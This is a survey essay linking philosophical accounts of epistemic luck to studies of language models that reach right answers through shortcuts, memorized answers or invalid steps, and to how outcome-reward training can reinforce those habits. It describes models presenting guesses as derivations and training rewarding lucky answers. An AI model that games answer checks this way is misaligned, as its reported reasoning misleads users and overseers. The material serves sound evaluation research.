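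Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, tries to block this escape with a pair of cases that need opposite treatment. In one, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and wrongly believes that it keeps living brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. To hide this, he tells Roger that MI6 does no such thing, which is true. Novak is reliable on every other subject, and the technology doesn't exist in any nearby world. Roger's belief is true by luck, but neither it nor anything else he might learn from Novak about the world seems likely to be false.

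The defender can still point to a false belief that Roger could easily have formed, that Novak himself thinks there are no such brains. If that belief counts, Roger's original belief is unsafe, as it should be.

The other case concerns Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it from reliable sources because the evidence supports it. Her pupils learn that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and most philosophers would say the pupils know it. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches, so the pupils could easily have formed a false belief about her opinion. If such errors count, the pupils lack knowledge, but if they don't, Roger's lucky belief is safe.

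One reply is that Roger relies on what Novak thinks, whereas the pupils rely on the curriculum. Zhao removes this difference by supposing that the pupils' parents have told them to believe Stella because she knows everything she teaches. But this makes it less obvious that the pupils have knowledge, since they now trust her for a false reason. The dilemma works only if the two cases are alike in every way relevant to safety and still call for opposite verdicts, and a defender can reasonably doubt that Zhao has found two such cases. Zhao allows for a principled new account of which beliefs count, but says nobody has supplied one.

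### Requiring an explanation

Gaultier argues that Austen's belief is lucky because nothing connects it to the fact that makes it true. He proposes that a belief in a necessary truth escapes luck only if there is an explanatory connection between the belief and the fact. Bogardus and Perrin go further and hold that knowing something is simply believing it because it is true, a view they call explanationism. To test for this, they take an explanation of why the person holds the belief, remove every detail it doesn't need, and check that the belief's truth remains.

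This separates two students who both simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One divides both numbers by 16, so her belief depends on the facts that 16 is 1 × 16 and 64 is 4 × 16, which make the answer correct. The other crosses out the 6 in both numbers. We can explain his belief just as well without mentioning that the answer is true, and the same kind of explanation would account for his false belief that 16/65 is 1/5.

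Bogardus and Perrin also argue that knowledge doesn't require safety at all. In their example, Smith reads the time, 8:22, from the world's most accurate clock. A radioactive substance nearby could have decayed at any moment and frozen the clock at 8:22, but it hasn't. Smith could easily have looked a minute earlier or later, found the clock frozen, and been wrong. Even so, she believes that it is 8:22 because it is, and Bogardus and Perrin think she clearly knows it. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, who defend a form of safety, would count only worlds where conditions are at least as normal as the actual ones, so they could discount worlds where the clock is frozen.

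The demon's calculator is awkward for explanationism. The demon chooses each answer because it is correct, so the truth helps to explain why Sam believes it. On Bogardus and Perrin's view, Sam therefore seems to have knowledge. Gaultier avoids this result because he claims only that this explanatory connection between truth and belief is necessary for knowledge. Other philosophers have offered five counterexamples to the claim that it is sufficient, and Bogardus and Perrin reject all five in a later paper. *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) argues against the claim that it is necessary, using two cases about knowledge gained by deduction.

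In mathematics, it is unclear how a fact could explain anyone's belief. Platonists hold that mathematical facts concern abstract objects, which have no causes or effects. Gaultier argues that there could then be no explanatory connection between these facts and people's beliefs, and that mathematical knowledge would be impossible. Since people do have such knowledge, he concludes that platonism is implausible. A platonist could answer that mathematical truths could not have been different and that evolution made people's mathematical beliefs almost inevitable, so it is not a coincidence that the beliefs match the truths. Gaultier replies that this combines two separate explanations without connecting the beliefs to the facts. A reader who is more confident in platonism than in the requirement that knowledge have an explanatory connection to the facts could reject that requirement instead.

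Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle that favours the platonist. They hold that evidence that doesn't show a belief to be false can undermine it only by giving a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Learning that a belief has no explanatory link to the facts would not be enough by itself to undermine it.

An auditor who adopts the explanatory requirement has to investigate how the answer arose. A record of right and wrong answers is useful evidence but can't settle that question, as shown by the example of the two students who cancel in the same four fractions. For a model, the auditor would want to know whether the reasons that make the answer correct helped produce it.

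### Worlds that are possible for all one knows

Collin keeps both tests but changes the worlds. Before working it out, a person can't exclude the possibility that 56 × 83 is 4,642, although the product is 4,648 in every possible world. Collin calls a description of how things might turn out to be a scenario. A scenario counts for a person who has not ruled it out a priori, that is, by reasoning without further observation. Sensitivity then becomes:

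In the closest scenarios that S has not ruled out and in which p is false, S does not believe p by the same method.

Mathema now fails without any appeal to other statements. If 12 × 13 were not 156, he would still have trusted a display of 156, and that display does not depend on the true product. A working calculator passes, because it would have shown the true product whatever it was. The student who crosses out the 6s fails, since he would have written 1/4 whatever the value of 16/64. René and Austen also fail, because neither the cult's list nor God's choice depended on whether Fermat's last theorem was true.

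Safety is harder to repair, because a scenario with different arithmetic might seem too remote to matter. Collin therefore measures distance from a partial description, which includes only how S formed the belief. A scenario is more distant if it contradicts that description, but not if it fills in something the description leaves open. A description of someone tossing a coin to decide between two products leaves the true product open, so scenarios where the coin gives the wrong answer are just as close as those where it gives the right one.

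This works well for answers that come from a calculator, a list or a coin, but it is less informative about proofs. Someone who has proved p has ruled out every scenario in which p is false, and so passes trivially. The result then depends entirely on what counts as ruling out a scenario, which Collin leaves to a separate account of a priori knowledge.

Collin's treatment of a case from Nenad Miščević shows the gap. Jane makes two errors in a proof, but they cancel out and she reaches the correct result. The errors are very hard to spot, so Miščević regards her as justified but lucky. Collin replies that Jane can't have understood the proof and therefore lacks the justification that this kind of knowledge needs. He reaches that verdict by looking at the steps of her proof, and the scenarios do nothing to support it. An auditor using Collin's approach would check a source by asking whether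 it would have given the same answer if the truth had been different, but would have to check a derivation line by line.

### Impossible worlds

Melchior changes the set of worlds more directly. He uses Daniel Nolan's account, which supplements the possible worlds with impossible ones, where a necessary truth is false. Some statements about impossible suppositions can then be true and others false. For example, it can be true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared.

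In Melchior's main example, Damien belongs to a satanic cult which teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. He is bad at arithmetic and relies on this doctrine to conclude, correctly, that 352 + 314 = 666. He would reach that conclusion in all the nearby possible worlds, so his belief meets Nozick's adherence condition. But in the closest impossible worlds where 352 + 314 is something else, he still believes that it is 666. His belief is therefore insensitive, as sensitivity theorists wanted.

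Adding impossible worlds helps the safety condition only if some worlds with different arithmetic are very close to ours. Melchior thinks that some philosophers will be unwilling to accept this. Nolan suggests that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. If so, the worlds near Damien are all possible ones, and Damien's belief remains trivially safe. Sensitivity doesn't require impossible worlds to be close, because it concerns the closest worlds where the belief is false, however distant they are.

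Both tests still need a way to compare impossible worlds. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* points out that few philosophers have worked one out in detail, and argues that a leading attempt, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, has a counterintuitive result. A calculator illustrates the difficulty. If 12 × 13 were 157, a working calculator would display 157 only if the arithmetic its circuits carry out had also changed, and the supposition doesn't settle how much else would change.

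Since nobody can observe a world with different arithmetic, an auditor can instead change the problem so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the new answer is also correct. If 16/64 becomes 16/65, the student who cancels digits wrongly writes 1/5, while the student who looks for a common factor finds that the fraction is already in its lowest terms.

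## How often do language models get the right answer by unsound reasoning?

Researchers who count right answers with bad reasoning have reported rates from about 1% to more than 90%. They tested different models on different problems and disagreed about what makes reasoning bad.

In one of the broadest counts, published in August 2026, Ren and colleagues audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for shortcuts in place of the intended derivation. Shortcuts appeared in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and in 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions at the edge of what models can do. In a separate set of 603 solutions to easy problems, the rate was 2.2%. For mathematics alone, the three rates were 38.3%, 41.3% and 0.5%.

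These percentages include solutions with wrong final answers. Out of every 1,000 solutions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model used as a weak reference, about 604 contained a shortcut, 101 had the right answer, and about 45 had both. Shortcuts therefore appeared in 44.1% of its correct answers, the highest share of any model. The lowest share was 8.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With all eleven models weighted equally, about 19% of correct answers involved a shortcut.

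The pooled rates also seem to be weighted towards weaker models. Ren and colleagues report an overall rate of 33.2% on the harder problems, which equals the average for the six models they tested first. The average for all eleven is 28.6%. When they included only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates fell to 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

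Newer versions usually take fewer shortcuts. On the same 289 problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

### The experts and the automatic judge

There were thousands of expert-level solutions, too many to read by hand, so Ren and colleagues built an automatic judge and tested it against human labels. Working blind, 21 PhD experts in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions as clean or as shortcuts. Each solution went to one expert, who later reviewed their own labels. They used 180 of the solutions to refine the judge's instructions and the other 120 to test it.

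The judge is a majority vote of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They receive the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so they can't simply flag every wrong answer. When one of the three wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must agree before it counts as a shortcut. The judge agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions.

All 300 labelled solutions came from the three models that make up the judge, so the test covered only the two-vote rule. For the other eight models, any two of the three judges could flag a solution, which makes a flag more likely. Gemini's 8.2% may be partly due to the more lenient two-vote rule, so its lead over models outside the panel is hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues recognised this problem when they compared versions within a family, and used a single outside judge for each family.

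The test for a correct answer is also loose. It accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer, and its instructions give 981 as an acceptable match for 979. That is reasonable for a measured quantity in physics, but in a counting problem 981 would be wrong. Some of the mathematical shortcuts credited with reaching a correct answer may therefore have reached a wrong one close to it.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

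Ren and colleagues say that all their rates are lower bounds, because the judge misses more shortcuts than it invents. It missed 40 of the 103 that experts had confirmed, or 39%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, or 17%. But whether the reported rate is too low also depends on how common shortcuts really are. If p is their true share, the judge should report

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p).

The judge reports a rate below the true rate p only when p is greater than 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. If 50 of 100 solutions contain shortcuts, the judge correctly flags about 31 of them and wrongly flags about 8 of the others, for a total of 39, which is too low. If only 10 contain shortcuts, it correctly flags 6 and wrongly flags 15, for a total of 21, about twice the true number.

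For mathematics the threshold is higher. The published figures imply that the judge missed 11 of 45 confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 9 of 53 clean solutions. At those error rates, the judge undercounts solutions with shortcuts only if they make up more than about 41% of all solutions.

The 17% false-alarm rate can't apply everywhere, however. On the easy problems the judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total, so its false-alarm rate there must be far lower. Even on hard problems, 17% is probably too high because of how Ren and colleagues chose their sample. To get enough shortcuts to study, they deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged (107 of the 300). The sample therefore overrepresents clean solutions that look suspicious. It also overrepresents shortcuts that are easy to spot, so the 39% miss rate is probably too low. Both effects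 would bring the threshold below 30%, but it isn't clear how far.

An appendix corrects for the sampling, using the earlier judge and the three models whose solutions the experts had read. The correction raises the estimated rate in every subject (in physics, from about 13% to 22%), which is good reason to think the pooled rates for those models are too low. It doesn't show that the rates for each model separately or for credited answers alone are too low, and a figure as small as 8.2% could easily be too high.

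### Shortcuts and unsupported answers

Even a perfect count of shortcuts would not be a count of lucky answers, because a solution classed as a shortcut can still prove its answer. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a shortcut must fail to establish the answer independently. Their own example is a search for six consecutive primes with a given product, which they think fails because it shows only that one candidate matches the product. But prime factorisation is unique, so one match is enough to prove the answer.

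Such an answer depends on somebody actually doing the checks. In one of the audited solutions, a model claimed to have shown by exhaustive checking that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. An automatic judge had accepted the claim before an expert did the arithmetic and found the factors.

Other shortcuts leave a real gap in the reasoning. One problem asked for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model guessed that each term was a multiple of some constant, rounded down. It estimated a constant of about 1.6 from the tenth term, 16, and chose the golden ratio, about 1.618, because it fitted. But 1.61 fits the listed terms just as well, so they can't support the model's choice. The two constants first give different results at the thirteenth term, which is 21 for the golden ratio and 20 for 1.61.

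A model can also reach a correct answer by an invalid argument without taking a shortcut. In the moving-point problem, the model rightly tried to work backwards through the process, but it miscounted the stages and still reached the right point. A grader who checked only for shortcuts would probably accept this solution.

Ren and colleagues tested how often shortcuts and incorrect steps overlap. They gave a model that looks for incorrect steps 109 right answers reached by shortcuts and 117 reached without them. It found no error in 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts and reported an error in 53.0% of those without. Their range of 8.2% to 44.1% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for lucky answers, because it includes some conclusive searches and leaves out mistakes other than shortcuts that happened not to affect the answer.

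### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

Ren and colleagues also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. The three models from the judging panel each attempted 336 hard problems, first with an ordinary request to show their reasoning and then with four versions of a stricter instruction. All four versions let a model decline to answer if it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess.

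| Instruction | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer, or justify a complete search | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Commit to a method and mark guesses | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

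Ren and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points under the strictest instruction against shortcuts, and that the share of clean right answers fell too. They argue that forbidding shortcuts would have produced more clean solutions if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts. They conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected real ability.

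The results only partly support this. Shortcuts accounted for 4.8 of the 8.2 points, and right answers that the judge considered clean accounted for the other 3.4. The strictest instruction therefore also stopped models from giving answers they could support. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most affected. Its clean right answers fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell by less than one point. On competition mathematics, the instruction to prove uniqueness raised clean right answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could solve some of those problems after all.

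The instruction that allowed complete searches seems the better compromise. It removed about a third of the credited shortcuts without reducing the total number of clean answers. But the same fallible judge scored all these solutions, and a model told to show a derivation may write up a guess as one. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be shortcuts that the judge missed.

### The gap in 2025

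Earlier studies examined whether each solution was sound, whatever method the model used. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathOlympiadEval, a dataset with solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models were right 80.1% of the time, but human annotators found the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases.

The annotators were graduate students with experience in math competitions, and three of them reviewed each label in turn. They required every step to follow from the problem and the steps before it, so a single calculation error was enough to fail a solution. Of the 117 right answers, 58 (49.6%) had sound reasoning. The models gave 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none with a sound solution.

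*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a still wider gap on IneqMath, a test of 200 new inequality problems. Some of them ask for the best constant in an inequality. For example, the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b is 2. Trying a = b = 1 shows that no larger constant works. Proving that 2 always works takes another step, such as noticing that a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative. A model that answers 2 after trying a few values has the right constant but hasn't proved that the inequality holds for all positive a and b.

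The other problems ask which relation holds between two expressions, with six options. Always picking the most common relation would answer 26.0% of them correctly.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. One automatic judge checked the final answer, and four others checked for faults in the reasoning: conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, improper use of approximations, and miscalculations. A solution had to pass all five checks. OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to 62.5% of the problems but passed every check on only 8.0%. xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% and 6.0% on the same two measures, and OpenAI's o3 scored 37.0% and 21.0%.

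Missing steps were by far the most common fault, and on average 85.0% of solutions failed that check. A competent reader could easily fill some of the gaps but could not fill others. The judge that checked calculations agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, but it had little effect on the results because models passed its check in 93.2% of cases.

Human graders reached a less severe verdict in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025). They read the proofs behind right answers to contest problems, with rules that allowed minor omissions, and found that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same final-answer accuracy as o3, but requiring a valid proof lowered its score by only about 8%.

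### Later measurements

Some newer models justify nearly all their answers to contest problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 382 difficult problems, mostly from competitions that require proofs. An automatic judge checked the final answer and then whether each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, so it gave a right answer that the judge found unjustified on at most 6.6%. Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, passed both checks on only 8.1%.

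The judge was sometimes too lenient. Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and examined the disagreements by hand. In ten cases, the judge had accepted a solution that left out an important step, so some of the 93.4% may have similar gaps.

In the same comparison, checking only the final answer matched GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole proof for 73.0% of the solutions, compared with 91.5% when the judge also checked for completeness. A correct proof can't end in a wrong answer, so nearly all of the other 27% must be right answers with proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected.

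*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) covers physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam rather than mathematics, but it classifies errors by their role in the solution. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 problems, and together they gave 154 right answers. Of the solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false statement. In eight of these, the model later corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that could not change the answer. Only two had no valid argument for the answer.

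In one of the two, the question was how many of an equation's eigenvalues are less than 14. The model wrongly argued that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, so it counted zero and one pair and answered three. The supposed pair is really two different eigenvalues, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are less than 14, so three is correct. If one had been 13.9 and the other 14.1, the same argument would have given the wrong answer.

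These numbers are small, and locating the errors was difficult. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained errors. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false merely because the model did not justify it, so their method would miss many of the gaps that IneqMath penalised.

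Models may also have become more open about guessing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses questions from recent research papers, many of which were unsolved until the paper appeared. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol explicitly presented all its wrong answers as guesses. This helps a reader decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't show what share of the right answers were also guesses.

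### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The figures look more alike when each one is a share of right answers:

| Study | What counts against a right answer | Share of right answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that doesn't follow | 50.4% |
| Sheng and colleagues | A missing step or any of three other faults | 43% for o3, 87% for o1 |
| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut in place of the intended derivation | 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model |
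| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | 15.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% |

Only the last two rows cover the same solutions, so we can be sure that the twelvefold difference between their rates comes from the definition. In the other rows, the models, problems and judges differ too. For instance, the fall from 50.4% to 15.6% doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because one figure is for mathematics under a rule that requires every step to follow logically, and the other is for physics under a rule that excuses missing justification.

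Wrong reference answers can make lucky answers seem more common than they are. Graders using them reject correct, well-reasoned answers and accept false answers that happen to match, even though the reasoning behind a false answer must contain a mistake. Of the 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that most of the supposed model errors its auditors examined on such questions were faults in the benchmark. With flawed questions removed and the grading corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.28% to 78.66%.

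The rate depends on how long a solution the user asks for. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, the share of problems on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks fell by 31.7 percentage points. The models' shortened solutions often skipped important steps or stated them without proof.

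## Where do lucky answers come from, and does training reward them?

Lucky answers may come from memory, good guesses or mistakes that happen not to matter. Mang and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They first trained it on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward, which gave a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

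### Six kinds of fault

The trained model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which unsound solutions had reached right answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the solutions by hand and revised the list, which ended up with six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
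| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then continues with the correct value, x = 73 | 21 |
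| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

One solution can contain several of these faults, and some are more serious than others. A reader can often repair the most common one in a line, by checking the case x = 0, but a miracle step contains no argument to repair. The faults also differ in what they reveal about where the answer came from. In the probability example, the faulty calculation produced 29, but a model that calculates −827 and carries on with 73 must have got 73 some other way.

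Mang and colleagues looked for the same faults in larger models, using 32 problems. On each one, the small model had found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each larger model tried each problem once. Human annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Some of o4-mini's "unsound" answers may only have lacked detail, because it wrote very short solutions. Mang and colleagues chose the problems to provoke failure, so these rates don't show how often the models fail on ordinary problems. Ren and colleagues' audit of 2026 models is a better measure of that.

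One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive real numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found one such pair by trial, tried some others without success, and declared it the only one. It was right, and the missing proof is short. For positive numbers, x + y is at least 2√(xy), with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, and that the two sides are equal only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

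### Asking for the answer alone

To find out how a model could jump to a right answer, Mang and colleagues told the small model to give its final answer with no working. They used beam search, which follows many likely outputs in parallel, to list its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems where the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives.

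Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one at most 6.4% of the time. The model therefore has some information about the answer before it writes any working. Mang and colleagues consider four explanations.

They doubt that the problems were simply easy, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first attempt even when it shows its working. But this compares one attempt with 64 candidates, and the success rate within 64 attempts would be a fairer comparison. Some models can also calculate a good deal without writing anything down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems right with no written reasoning. Opus is much more capable, so this doesn't explain the small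 model's results, but it shows that a model can answer directly without having memorized the answer.

Blind guessing is an unlikely explanation, since many answers in one of the benchmarks are formulas, intervals or functions. Estimation is harder to exclude. Mang and colleagues argue against it because the model did about equally well on that benchmark and on the AIME, where estimation should work much better. Yet one of their examples looks like estimation. Two players take turns removing tokens from a stack, and the task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The model's candidates included 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, roughly a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. The right answer is 809, or about two fifths. A model trying simple fractions of 2,024 could have listed 809 without having seen the problem before.

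The remaining explanation is that the model had seen the problems and their answers in its original training text. Mang and colleagues think that memory probably contributed, citing the higher figure for miracle steps as evidence. But a miracle step is by definition a jump to something the working did not supply, so estimation or hidden calculation would also produce a higher figure. The difference may also rest on only about four answers, if the comparison used the 21 miracle steps in the table.

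Mang and colleagues accept that they have shown only a correlation. The probe shows that the model could have produced the answer without working through the problem, but not that it did so in a particular solution. Occasionally a model writes that it is guessing. One that Ren and colleagues audited wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it.

### Better evidence of memory

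A more direct test is to show a model part of a problem and check whether it can complete it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark newer than both models, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

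In one case, a related Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. It also wrote a complete derivation, so the answer was not lucky, even if the model reproduced all of it from memory.

Memorization can make useless training look effective. Wu and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that the Qwen model improves on MATH-500 even when the rewards are random, while Llama gains little or nothing. They then generated new arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

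Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the Qwen model for the source of the improvement. They copied internal signals from a version trained on misleading rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, where strengthening or weakening certain units could raise or lower the model's scores on the memorised benchmarks. They found no such pattern in Llama.

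This evidence is causal, unlike that of Mang and colleagues, but it comes from a different model trained with deliberately uninformative rewards. Yan and colleagues also classed a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They did find signs that Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family as the one Mang and colleagues studied, had memorised benchmarks.

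### How an outcome reward reinforces a shortcut

Whatever the source of a lucky answer, training can make it more common. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and receives a score for each attempt. A widely used version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. Each solution earns an outcome reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score.
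4. It adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

The last step applies to the whole text of a solution, including any reasoning that contributed nothing. Suppose a model writes eight solutions. One is a sound derivation, two recall the right answer after confused working, and five are wrong. The average score is 3/8, so each of the three right solutions gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. Each recalled answer gets as much credit as the derivation, so the two together get twice as much reinforcement.

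Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem as a formula. Let v be the probability that the model reasons validly, and e the probability that invalid reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

v + e(1 − v).

With v = 0.3 and e = 0.2, this is 0.44. The model could raise it to 0.58 by reasoning validly more often (v = 0.475) or, without any better reasoning, by doubling its luck (e = 0.4). An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

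One example is a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The goal is to identify the counterfeit in the fewest weighings on a balance. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would not balance in this arrangement either, so the model's deductions from it are invalid. But its answer, two weighings, matches the reference answer and earns the full reward. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of correct answers.

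Training rewards flawed reasoning more often when the answer is easy to guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that this happens when multiple-choice questions have few or implausible wrong options. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for this kind of training.

### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is right more often. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, a the chance that such a solution has the right answer, and b the same chance for an unsound solution. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Sound solutions then score above the average by

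(1 − p)(a − b),

and unsound ones score below it by p(a − b). With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the average is 0.42, so sound solutions are 0.48 above it and unsound ones 0.12 below. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

The proof requires a to be greater than b, an assumption that Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They concede that this assumption can fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers, and that training may then reinforce the habit.

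Even when the assumption holds, training can still reinforce a particular shortcut. Suppose 20% of solutions are sound derivations, which are right 90% of the time. Another 20% recall the answer and are right 95% of the time, and the remaining 60% are failed attempts that are right 10% of the time. Unsound solutions are right only 31% of the time overall, so the assumption holds easily. But the average reward is 0.43, and recalled answers average 0.52 above that, while derivations average 0.47 above it. Training will make both more common at the expense of the failed attempts. Once failed attempts are rare, nearly all the remaining unsound solutions will be recalled answers. Then b is greater than a, and training starts to replace derivations with recall.

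Wen and colleagues also tested their view. Earlier researchers had measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. They found that, given enough attempts, an untrained model solves at least as many problems as one trained on outcome rewards, and concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K counts lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), the chance that at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and sound reasoning. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four reach the right answer and only one of those four has sound reasoning. Two attempts picked at random will include a right answer 67% of the time, but a right answer with sound reasoning only 20% of the time.

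One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. By Pass@K, the untrained model caught up as K increased. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on a third that contains many physics problems.

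In their own training run, sound reasoning became more common from the first steps, as the theory predicts, but progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, too, correct answers increased faster than sound reasoning.

Work from 2026 gives the optimistic view some support. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve others. Because the test counted right answers, some of the gains may have been lucky. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when a model's most common answer to a problem is right, and does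 harm when the right answer appears among its attempts but isn't the most common. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model tends to write but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, because such a model could still write sound solutions more often.

### Marking the whole solution

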